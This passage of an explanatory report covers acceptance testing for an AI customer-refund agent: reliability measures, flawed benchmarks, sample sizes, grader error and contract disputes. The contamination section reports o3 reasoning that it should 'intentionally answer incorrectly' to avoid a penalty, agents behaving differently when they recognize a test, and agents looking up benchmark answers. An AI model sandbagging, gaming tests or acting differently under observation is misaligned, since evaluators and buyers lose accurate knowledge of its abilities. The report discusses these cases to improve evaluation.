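| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail, changed data formats | The agent copes when the carrier's database is down or a customer phrases things oddly |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared that with the result | The agent hands over the cases it would have got wrong |
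| Safety | Had an AI model look for broken rules and rate how serious they were | The agent doesn't pay the wrong account or reveal somebody else's order |

One formula for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that gets a task right in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that gets it wrong in all five, because the formula is meant to measure only repeatability. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

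Over two years of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many struggled when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Recent models did judge their own chances of success more accurately and break far fewer rules.

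The rule agents broke most often on τ-bench was to charge or refund the correct amount. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, on a scale where the worst kind counts as 1. Suppose the refund agent exposes another customer's order in 1% of conversations and breaks no other rule. Its safety score is 0.99, although it has exposed 500 customers in a month. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85. So the researchers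 treat safety as a separate limit that an agent has to meet, much as the retailer's contract sets a separate limit for each class of failure.

The researchers acknowledge that their method involved a good deal of judgment. Others could choose different measures and weights, and the AI model that looked for broken rules makes mistakes. They used only two benchmarks, with one software framework for each. Where they could, they also set the models to vary their wording as little as possible, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. The newest models in the *Humanity's First Exam* table came out after the study.

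Better models will probably make the refund agent more reliable, but the retailer would still need to measure reliability separately. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the models with the best one-try scores are nearly always the best at getting everything right too. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that no model is close to perfect on realistic tasks. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Even an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would make 50 mistakes a month, and the retailer would need to know whether it had refunded wrong amounts or exposed addresses.

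The reliability a buyer needs also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may suit a person who reviews its output but be inadequate when it works alone. The refund agent works alone except when it hands over, so a score that looks fine for an office assistant may be far too low for it.

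### Correct but not good enough to use

An automated grader may not check everything the buyer cares about. The best evidence for this comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and a program runs tests the model has not seen to decide whether the change works.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means adopting it.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Some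 changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted years earlier, and METR adjusted its figures for that. The models got one attempt with no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR concludes only that a reader who takes the score at face value may overestimate how useful the models are, not that they were incapable of better work.

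A refund agent could pay the right amount to the right card, and a scoring program would mark the conversation as correct. But if the agent said the money would arrive "shortly" when the bank takes ten days, the customer might call the shop twice in the following week. The retailer bought the agent to reduce those calls, but the program wouldn't count them.

### Faulty answer keys

A benchmark may contain errors. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and in 2025 researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key or instructions with more than one reasonable reading. A flawless agent would have scored 52% if every error had counted against it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks, and the agents' accuracy improved significantly. The agents also looked better at judging their own chances of success, because a faulty key makes an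 agent look overconfident when it is confident and right. Kirgis and colleagues examined records of the airline conversations and found that, because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, leading agents' chance of succeeding five times out of five had been understated by nearly 50%.

Benchmark errors can hurt suppliers or help them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models often failed them. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because of how the problems were chosen. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set. Many of the flawed tests were too strict. One required a new function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct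 fix that used another name failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some of the broken tasks had tests that passed incomplete work. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

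The retailer should expect the same problems in its own test. *Humanity's First Exam* dropped 115 of its remaining 251 question families after a final check for ambiguity and wrong answers, even though the questions had been written with care and solved by people. A contract that makes payment depend on a test needs a way to correct the answer key. Otherwise a supplier with a good agent can fail because somebody copied the wrong refund amount into a spreadsheet, and the two companies will argue about the test instead of the agent's performance.

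### Published questions and recognized tests

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the internet, which can include published benchmarks. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. OpenAI had one model question three others, including two from competitors, about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce some of the original human fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its ID number alone. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and it stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark.

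An agent with access to the right files or websites can find the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that visited a website that stored the benchmark's data, and others that found the finished solution in a project's history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

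Contamination may be accidental, but developers have little reason to look for it. *Design*, another chapter of the Stanford book, calls this rational for a company whose market value depends on its ranking. Testers have started keeping their questions secret in response. NIST began an evaluation program in July 2026 with data that developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports, and Google has published only about a fifth of *Humanity's First Exam*. A retailer has an advantage because its past conversations have never been public. It loses some of that advantage when it gives them to the supplier, who can then adjust the agent until it passes tests based on them.

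A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues quote the reasoning that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote during a test of its physics knowledge. The model predicted a penalty for doing too well and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered doing badly on purpose but answered honestly, so it got the same score as a model that had never considered it. The scores alone would not have revealed either episode.

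The retailer has more to fear from an agent that does the opposite and follows the rules more carefully in a test than with real customers. Test conversations are often easy to spot because the customers have names like Jane Smith, spell everything correctly, and all bought something yesterday. It is hard to say how often recognizing a test would change an ordinary customer-service agent's behavior, but a buyer can, at modest cost, make the test harder to recognize.

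### What scores are good for

Despite these problems, benchmark scores carry information and people can use them to compare models, as METR says. Even a faulty answer key does limited harm in a comparison, because it usually lowers every bidder's score. A retailer with twelve bids can reasonably use scores on a customer-service benchmark to drop the suppliers whose agents do far worse than the rest. It should not use them to choose between 94% and 96%, because that gap could come from the choice of questions, a different reasoning setting or a model trained on some of the answers.

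Scores are also good for noticing a decline. Suppose release 4.2 of the refund agent handled 1,140 of a fixed set of 1,200 conversations correctly, and release 4.3, on the same settings, handles 1,090. The retailer can see that something has changed without knowing how well the 1,200 represent its customers. Benchmark accuracy, in NIST's sense, is the right measure here because both releases were tested on the same conversations. The supplier should find out which conversations the new release gets wrong before any customer talks to it.

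## Designing an acceptance test with known error rates

An acceptance test has to determine whether the refund agent will fail the retailer's customers more often than the contract allows. Because the retailer can only review a sample of conversations, the test will sometimes pass a bad agent (the buyer's risk) and sometimes fail a good one (the supplier's risk). The parties can't eliminate either risk, but they can calculate both before they sign.

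Factories have long sold goods on these terms. *Optimum Multiple Sampling Plan Based on the Process Capability Index* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer and the buyer agree on a good quality level, a poor one, and the risks of rejecting the first and accepting the second, then work out an inspection plan. The refund contract allows unauthorized refunds in at most 1% of conversations, so 1% is the poor level. If the supplier's own tests put the agent's true rate at 0.2%, that can serve as the good level. The test should then have about a 5% chance of passing an agent at 1% and about a 5% chance of failing one at 0.2%.

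Statistics can't determine the 1% limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the acceptable failure probability is a value judgment, which an authority should set before anyone measures the system. In aviation, for example, a flight-control function may fail at most once in a billion hours. The retailer's judgment is mostly about money, since a 1% limit permits 500 unauthorized refunds a month, or $20,000 at $40 each. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies rate by volume, and finds that language models with comparable scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures.

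### Drawing the cases

A supplier's engineers test to find faults, so they favor strange and difficult requests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares this to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly. An acceptance test is more like the driving exam. It is supposed to predict how the system will perform in ordinary use, so it has to resemble ordinary use.

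Counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao recalls a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A supplier can therefore report many repairs to an agent without having made it much more reliable.

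The retailer first checks the contract's operating profile, a table of request types and their shares, against a year of past conversations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends dividing requests by whatever predicts difficulty, including how much evidence is available. For the refund agent, that means separating missing parcels with a carrier's record from those without one. The retailer then draws conversations at random from the whole year, no more than one per customer.

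Each test case drawn from a past customer conversation should contain the customer's first message, the order and delivery records as they stood that day, and a note of what the customer knows and wants. A tester or another AI model can then play the customer. Replaying the original conversation wouldn't work, because the new agent will ask different questions from the employee who handled it.

The plan worked out below needs 915 conversations. A random draw of that size would include only about 46 attempted frauds, although fraud accounts for 40% of the unauthorized refunds that the contract permits. The retailer therefore draws another 179 past fraud attempts, which makes 225. These extra cases have to stay out of the overall count, or fraud would make up 21% of the test and only 5% of the traffic. Suppose the agent fails 7 of the 225 frauds and 1 of the 869 other conversations. Dividing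 8 failures by 1,094 conversations gives 0.73%, but the right estimate weights each group by its share of real traffic:

0.95 × (1 / 869) + 0.05 × (7 / 225) = 0.26%

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the same correction when existing test cases are in the wrong proportions. Zhao points out that no weighting can make up for a kind of request that the test leaves out.

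### A test that allows no failures

The simplest plan is to require a clean record. If an agent fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that it gets through n separate conversations without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants an agent at the 1% limit to manage this only 5% of the time, so it solves 0.99ⁿ = 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a system must complete 299 test conversations with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, it must complete 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation, known as the rule of three. The rule also works in reverse, so after n conversations without a failure, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

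A clean-record rule like the one for severe defects in the Co-op's contract costs the buyer little but is harsh on the supplier of an agent whose output varies. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% is five times better than the contract requires, but it would fail the test 45% of the time (1 − 0.998²⁹⁹). A supplier that understands this will refuse the term or charge for the risk, and one that doesn't will be in dispute with the retailer within weeks.

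### A plan that protects both sides

The remedy is to test more conversations and allow a few failures. If the test allows c failures in n conversations, an agent's chance of passing is the sum of its chances of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures. The chance of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations from n. The parties, or a spreadsheet, try different values until both risks are small enough. With 915 conversations and at most 4 failures, an agent at 1% passes 4.9% of the time and an agent at 0.2% passes 96.2% of the time.

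| True rate of unauthorized refunds | Passes with 0 failures in 299 | Passes with at most 4 in 915 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Both plans protect the retailer equally at the limit. The larger one costs three times as much but is fair to a good supplier.

In the middle row, an agent with a 0.5% error rate is twice as good as the contract requires but passes only about half the time. The test permits four failures in 915, so the supplier has to measure 0.44% or lower to prove that its rate is under 1%. Zhao gives an invented example of the same effect, in which a support service measures 1.8% against a limit of 2.5%. The upper end of the uncertainty is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, although it doesn't prove that the service is over the limit. The contract should state the permitted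 number of failures, because a supplier that reads only "1%" will expect to pass with nine.

A test that distinguishes a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate, with the same 5% risks, would need about 3,150 conversations and allow at most 22 failures. Whether that test is worth paying for depends on how good the agent is likely to be, so the retailer has a reason to rerun a sample before signing.

### A limit for each kind of failure

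The test needs a limit for each class of failure in the contract, much like the separate release gates that Liang proposes. The same 915 conversations can be used to test several limits. The figures for wrong amounts, and the good levels for fraud and data exposure, are this report's own assumptions.

| Failure | Poor level | Good level | Conversations | Failures allowed | Poor agent passes | Good agent fails |
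|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized refund, all requests | 1% | 0.2% | 915 | 4 | 5% | 4% |
| Unauthorized refund, attempted fraud | 8% | 3% | 225 | 11 | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong amount | 2% | 0.7% | the same 915 | 11 | 5% | 3% |
| Data exposure | 0.1% | 0% | the same 915 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Every extra limit gives a good agent another chance to fail. The supplier's risks in the first three rows add up to about 11%, so an agent that is good in every respect could fail the whole test about one time in ten. The parties can accept that or test more conversations. Proving the profile's other three limits separately would take 748 ordinary returns, 373 missing parcels and 299 faulty items, even with a clean-record test.

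In the last row of the table, an agent that exposes somebody's data once in a thousand conversations, or 50 times a month, has a 40% chance of completing the test without exposing any. As Liang notes, a test without critical failures does not prove that their probability is zero.

### Running the same case five times

A supplier may offer to run 183 conversations five times each, which also makes 915 runs. Repeated runs are useful for measuring pass^k, but they are weak evidence of the overall failure rate.

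How weak they are depends on the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if one run reveals nothing about the next and 1 if all the runs always agree. With m runs per case and a correlation of ρ, the evidence shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each case is run five times and the correlation between runs is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Dividing by 3.4, the 915 runs are worth about 269 separate conversations, fewer than even the clean-record test requires. To match 915 separate conversations, the supplier would have to run 623 cases five times each, or 3,115 runs, which would cost much more than running 915 different cases once.

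A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.25 to 0.81 in six collections of agent runs. In a collection of tool-use dialogues, 1,280 runs on 84 tasks were worth about 257 independent runs. In another collection, 520 runs on 13 computer-terminal tasks were worth about 30.

Gan and colleagues also tested how much grading an automatic grader could take over while keeping its error rate below a stated limit. With errors limited to 20%, a standard method that treats runs as independent let the grader decide 98% of the cases in one collection. But when they repeatedly redrew the set of tasks, errors exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to 5%. Under a 10% limit, the stricter methods they tried could not certify any automatic grading. With their own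 method, which resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, errors exceeded the limit in at most 1% of simulated trials with as few as 20 tasks, and the method still certified a useful share of the grading. The evidence against the standard method is limited, because it failed on one real collection but held up in their simulations.

Cases from different customers can also have correlated results. If 30 of the missing-parcel cases come from the same snowy week, the agent may handle all of them well or all of them badly, so the retailer should draw cases from the whole year.

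### When the grader is wrong

Someone or something has to decide whether each conversation passed. Suppose the supplier provides an AI grader that wrongly fails 0.5% of good conversations and misses 10% of bad ones. That sounds excellent, but an agent at 0.2% produces 499 good conversations for every bad one, and the false alarms swamp the real failures. The rate that the grader reports is

0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.005 = 0.68%

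Most of that comes from the second term. An agent with an apparent failure rate of 0.68% has only about a 26% chance of staying within 4 failures in 915 conversations, so the supplier's risk rises from 4% to 74% even though the agent hasn't changed.

This grader's false alarms and misses cancel out at a true failure rate of about 4.8%. The grader overestimates the failure rate below that point and underestimates it above, so an agent that pays 8% of fraudulent claims would look slightly better than it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same crossover for AI models that label forbidden content.

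There is a standard correction for grader error, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes out for failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.679% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), which is 0.2% again. But the parties have to measure the grader's two error rates by comparing its judgments with people's, and those measurements are also uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines both sources of uncertainty. If people had checked 400 good conversations to measure the false alarm rate, the corrected 0.2% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.2% from 1%. The correction works well for ordinary accuracy scores, but much less well for the low failure rates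 in this contract.

It is better to have a person read every conversation that the grader fails. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.2%, the grader would flag about six conversations in 915, which take less than an hour to read. This review removes the false alarms but not the misses, so an agent that fails 1% of conversations appears to fail 0.9%, and it passes the test 8.6% of the time instead of 4.9%. Increasing the sample from 915 to 1,017 conversations brings the buyer's risk back to 5%. To check the grader's 10% miss rate, the retailer can plant a couple of hundred conversations with known failures and count how many the grader catches. The retailer should write these conversations itself and keep them from the supplier.

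People could also read all 915. At six minutes each, that would take about 92 hours, which is little work compared with most software projects and may be sensible for a one-time acceptance test. The AI grader becomes valuable when the retailer has to repeat the test for every new version. People make mistakes too, so a second person should check the failures with either method.

An automatic grader can miss most of the problems that human reviewers find. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent in production that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the automated check that could block the agent caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found. In another, it caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

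The AI grader had flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described mistakes in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. But its scoring form had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and those scores didn't affect the result, because a conversation failed only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The retailer's grader therefore needs a heading for each class of failure in the contract, and each heading must count toward the result. It should also see the whole conversation and the payment record, because many of the defects the coffee agent's check missed involved several turns, such as an order confirmed after the customer had mentioned a dairy allergy.

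### Stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

A fixed-size test wastes money on an agent that fails three times in the first fifty conversations, because the outcome is already clear. But stopping whenever the result looks clear invalidates the calculated error rates. For example, if the supplier may restart the 299-conversation test after every failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 33% chance of a clean run of 299 within 915 conversations, compared with 5% in a single test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns more generally that repeated checks of a fixed-size test can raise the chance of a false certificate without limit.

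Sequential tests solve this because they are designed for early stopping. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s, and it is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The tester keeps a running number that starts at 1.

- After a conversation without a failure, multiply by 0.998 / 0.99, or about 1.008. This is how much likelier a clean conversation is from a 0.2% agent than from a 1% agent.
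- After a failure, multiply by 0.002 / 0.01, or one fifth.
- The agent passes if the number reaches 20 and fails if it drops to one twentieth.

An agent with no failures passes after 373 conversations, and each failure adds about 200 more. An agent fails the test if it has two failures in the first 29 conversations or three in the first 230. The test takes about 580 conversations on average for an agent with a 0.2% failure rate and about 410 for one with a 1% rate, compared with 915 in the fixed plan. An agent with a 0.2% failure rate fails the test less than 3% of the time.

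The guarantee holds because, if the agent's true rate is 1%, the running number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester looks or why the tester stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proves this for a broad family of such running numbers, even when the tester picks each new case based on earlier results. The extra testing required is modest, since a clean record has to last 373 conversations instead of 299.

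An agent with an error rate of about 0.5% can keep the test running for a long time without reaching either limit, so the contract needs a maximum, such as 1,500 conversations, and a rule for what happens if the test reaches it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives tests of AI agents a third verdict, "inconclusive", for this situation. In 7,605 trials with five models, its sequential test used 78% fewer runs than a fixed-size test.

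Other recent studies report savings as large, but most address easier problems than the retailer's. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cut between 57% and 97% of 2,000 planned trials in nine settings, changing scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. Its method stopped once the uncertainty interval was less than five points wide, which is far too wide to separate 0.2% from 1%. The method becomes more cautious when the measured rate falls below 1%, but it was designed to detect rare successes, so the retailer would have to count failures as the event being measured. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run, to reproduce the score of an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users to within about one point, which is accurate enough for tracking an agent from week to week.

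*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) found that reaching the same verdict as the full benchmark on which of two agents is better took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps, 25% for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and 90% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Running the cheapest τ-bench tasks first saved money, but with a quarter of the tasks done, the sample always failed to cover the airline, retail and telecom groups properly, and several verdicts were wrong. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) found that a desktop-control benchmark also needed only 15% to 25% of its tasks.

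A retailer choosing between two bidders could use such a shortcut. For acceptance, it needs the agent's own failure rate, and the number of test cases depends on the failure limit and the two risks, regardless of what share of a benchmark those cases make up. Certified stopping can also require more answers than it saves. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) tested a rule for deciding which answer an agent gives most often to a single question. The rule needed at least 53 answers before it could stop, even when they were all the same.

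### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose the retailer will tolerate one exposure of another customer's data in a million conversations, which at its volume is one every 20 months. The clean-record formula gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 3.0 million

At 50,000 conversations a month, that test would take five years, during which the supplier would replace the model many times. Sequential testing doesn't help, because it needs at least as many clean conversations.

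Some failures are also of a kind that nobody has thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a classical estimate for these: the chance that the next conversation produces a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations. If two of the agent's failures in 915 conversations were the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 2/915, or 0.2%, which would mean about 110 such conversations in the first month. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) turns this kind of question into a stopping rule that limits the risk of ending the tests too early, and adapts the rule to an imperfect AI grader. Testers can use the rule to show that unknown failures have become uncommon, but showing that they are as rare as one in a million would again take millions of conversations.

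Fraudsters change their wording when the agent refuses them, so, as Zhao points out, their success rate may differ from the rate in any sample of past traffic. The 225 fraud cases test the agent only against last year's tricks. The retailer should also pay people to attack the agent before acceptance and treat each successful attack as a fault to repair, without estimating a rate from the results.

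For the rarest and most expensive failures, the retailer needs limits that hold however the agent behaves. The order lookup software can return only the signed-in customer's orders, so the agent never has anyone else's address to reveal. The payment system can reject any refund over $200 that lacks an employee's approval, and any payment to an account other than the one that paid for the order. It can also hold a third refund to the same customer in a month until a person has reviewed it, so someone who finds a phrase that always gets a refund can take at most $400 a month per account.

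These rules should be written in ordinary program code rather than in the agent's instructions, because a model can misread its instructions or be persuaded to ignore them. Code is also much easier to test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) links each permitted and prohibited action to a specific operation of the agent's tools, and checks that the control on that operation works. A payment system that accepts a $201 refund without approval has the kind of defect judges have always dealt with in ERP disputes. An engineer can reproduce it, and the contract can prohibit it entirely.

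Limits also make it practical to test for very small failure rates. Suppose the retailer runs 2,995 conversations and the agent never asks for another customer's order. The retailer can then be 95% confident that the agent does so in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If the lookup software refuses all 2,995 forbidden requests in a separate test, the retailer can be equally confident that it wrongly allows fewer than one in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is below one in a million. Showing this takes about 6,000 trials instead of three million, though the confidence in the combined figure is slightly lower, at least 90%.

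The two checks may not fail independently. If the order system has merged the accounts of two customers with the same name, that one error will make the agent ask for the wrong order and the lookup software return it. The test of the lookup software should therefore include merged accounts, shared family addresses and customers who have changed their email address. The retailer should also ask the engineers who maintain the order system what else could make both checks fail together.

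## Running the test and deciding to go live

A well-designed acceptance test is useful only if the people in charge act on the result. At the American utility National Grid, the managers choosing a go-live date had strong reasons to ignore bad news.

### A go-live that could not wait

National Grid had already moved the launch of its new SAP system from December 2011 to July 2012, then to October and then to November 5. Belden, of the consultancy UpperEdge, writes that another delay would have lasted five months, cost about $50 million and sent the company back to its regulator to ask for more money. Some groups inside the company had reported problems with the system, but a state audit found that this information was "subsumed by a push to go live", according to CIO. The system launched days after Hurricane Sandy, when many of its intended users had missed their training.

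The testing had missed obvious errors. National Grid's managers told the auditors that testers had tried too few scenarios with too little data, and that the data from the old systems was poor. The first payroll run paid some workers the wrong amount and others nothing. In New York State alone, more than 6,500 hourly employees did not get their full pay on time, in about 32,000 incidents over 19 weeks, according to Long Island Exchange. The company hired 850 contractors to sort out pay, supplies and accounts. The audit put the project's total cost at $945 million, against a planned $384 million, according to Newsday.

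Belden puts the cost of the cleanup at $585 million, almost 12 times the cost of another delay. On those figures, waiting would have been worthwhile even if it had cut the chance of this outcome by only nine percentage points. The managers could not have known how much the cleanup would cost, but they knew that people inside the company had doubts.

National Grid sued its integrator, Wipro, alleging among other things that Wipro had tested inadequately and failed to say that the system was not ready. Wipro replied that it had worked with skill and care and that National Grid had given it many positive evaluations, according to BloombergQuint (2017). Belden thought National Grid's case was weak because it had signed off on each stage and the decision to go live always rests with the client. The $75 million settlement covered about an eighth of the cleanup cost.

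The tire maker Bridgestone's suit against IBM involved the same argument in reverse. According to IEEE Spectrum, IBM said it had warned Bridgestone that the system was not ready and that Bridgestone launched it anyway. Both disputes would have been easier to settle with one extra document. Before go-live, the supplier should sign a statement listing every defect it knows of and its recommendation on whether to launch. A named executive at the buyer should then sign the decision. A supplier that leaves out a known defect has made a false statement in writing, and a buyer that launches against advice will find it hard to blame the supplier later.

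### What Rolls-Royce's contract left undefined

In October 2019 the carmaker Rolls-Royce hired Topalsson, a German software developer, to build a tool that would show customers realistic pictures of the cars they had configured. The contract was worth about €15 million, according to Geldards' *Key learning points for IT projects from the High Court*. Topalsson soon fell behind the original plan, and in March 2020 the companies agreed on a new plan with later dates. Both plans set deadlines for "Technical Go-Live", a term the contract did not define.

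Topalsson missed two of the new deadlines and was going to miss the third. It argued that it had already reached Technical Go-Live for some parts, and that the software only had to broadly work, even with open defects and unfinished tests. The High Court in London disagreed in 2023. RPC's *Rolls-Royce entitled to hit the brakes in dispute over termination* explains that the judge relied on the contract's wording and on the order of the steps in the plan. The software had to pass two tests before Technical Go-Live, one of how its parts worked together and one by its users.

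Topalsson also blamed Rolls-Royce for late access to systems, a poor subcontractor and changing requirements. The judge thought Topalsson's own commercial decisions were the most likely cause of the delays. Topalsson had chosen the subcontractor itself. Its complaint about growing requirements failed because it had never formally requested a change.

Rolls-Royce also made a mistake. Its first notice ending the contract was invalid because it relied on the original dates, which Rolls-Royce had already agreed to relax. The error was harmless because Topalsson had insisted that the contract continue, and a second notice based on the March dates succeeded. The judge valued Rolls-Royce's losses at €7.9 million, subtracted about €800,000 that Rolls-Royce owed Topalsson, and then applied a €5 million cap, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Topalsson GmbH v Rolls-Royce Motor Cars Ltd*. In 2024 the Court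 of Appeal decided that the cap applies before the subtraction, according to LexisNexis' *liability caps apply to each party before set-off when calculating quantum* (2024). That leaves Rolls-Royce with about €4.2 million.

The retailer's contract should define acceptance and go-live separately, because the retailer may need to use the agent before it passes the test. Acceptance could mean that the frozen version has met every limit in the test plan and the retailer's head of customer service has signed a certificate. Go-live could mean that the agent has started paying real customers without an employee approving each payment.

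### Acceptance by use or silence

Suppliers' contracts often state that a buyer accepts a system by using it in its business or by reporting no defect within, say, ten working days. Suppliers have a fair reason for such clauses, because without one a buyer could run the software for a year and never sign the certificate that releases the final payment.

Similarly, under section 35 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, an English buyer accepts goods if it keeps them beyond a reasonable time without rejecting them. Asking for repairs does not by itself count as acceptance. This helps buyers such as the Kingsway Hall hotel, which rejected its booking system after six months of attempted fixes. American buyers of goods can also accept by failing to reject, and they must then report any breach within a reasonable time or lose their remedy.

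A dispute over timely objections is now before a court in New York. The medical device maker Zimmer Biomet sued its integrator, Deloitte, in September 2025 for at least $172 million over an SAP system that went live in July 2024. According to Zimmer Biomet's lawyers, Loeb & Loeb, the suit alleges that Deloitte's team was inexperienced and delivered a system full of defects, for which the company paid $94 million in fees. After the launch, Zimmer Biomet cut its forecast for the year (Newmarker, 2025, *Zimmer Biomet sues Deloitte for $172M over 'disaster' of a project*).

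In November 2025, Deloitte asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Zimmer Biomet had not properly notified it of a breach and that a consumer protection law does not cover a private contract between two companies, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Deloitte asks court to throw out $172M Zimmer lawsuit*. Deloitte also argued that Zimmer Biomet approved each phase, that each invoice was tied to a deliverable, and that Zimmer Biomet did not object within the time the contract allowed, according to UpperEdge's *Deloitte's Defense Unfolds*. UpperEdge sells advice to software buyers, so its view that the contract was one-sided is not neutral, but its account of the defense is plausible and the argument is common. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

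The retailer can address the supplier's worry without giving up its right to object. If it has not signed or rejected within ten working days of receiving the test results, the supplier sends a reminder to a named executive, and the agent counts as accepted only if the retailer does not respond within another ten days. The contract should also state that a trial on live customers is not acceptance, because otherwise the retailer would accept the agent on the first day of the trial, before finding out whether it works.

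### Grades, retests and payment

Few large systems are free of defects at acceptance, so contracts usually let a system pass with a list of minor ones. The contract has to define each grade of severity by the defect's effect on the customer, because the two sides will disagree about what counts as "serious" once money depends on it. For the refund agent, the contract also has to separate faults in ordinary program code, which a single example can prove, from errors that matter only above a certain rate.

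| Grade | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment system pays $201 without approval, or the agent reveals another customer's order | One case fails the test |
| 2 | Unauthorized refunds and wrong amounts | Fails if the count exceeds the number in the test plan |
| 3 | Needless handovers above the agreed rate | Passes on condition that the supplier fixes them within 30 days |
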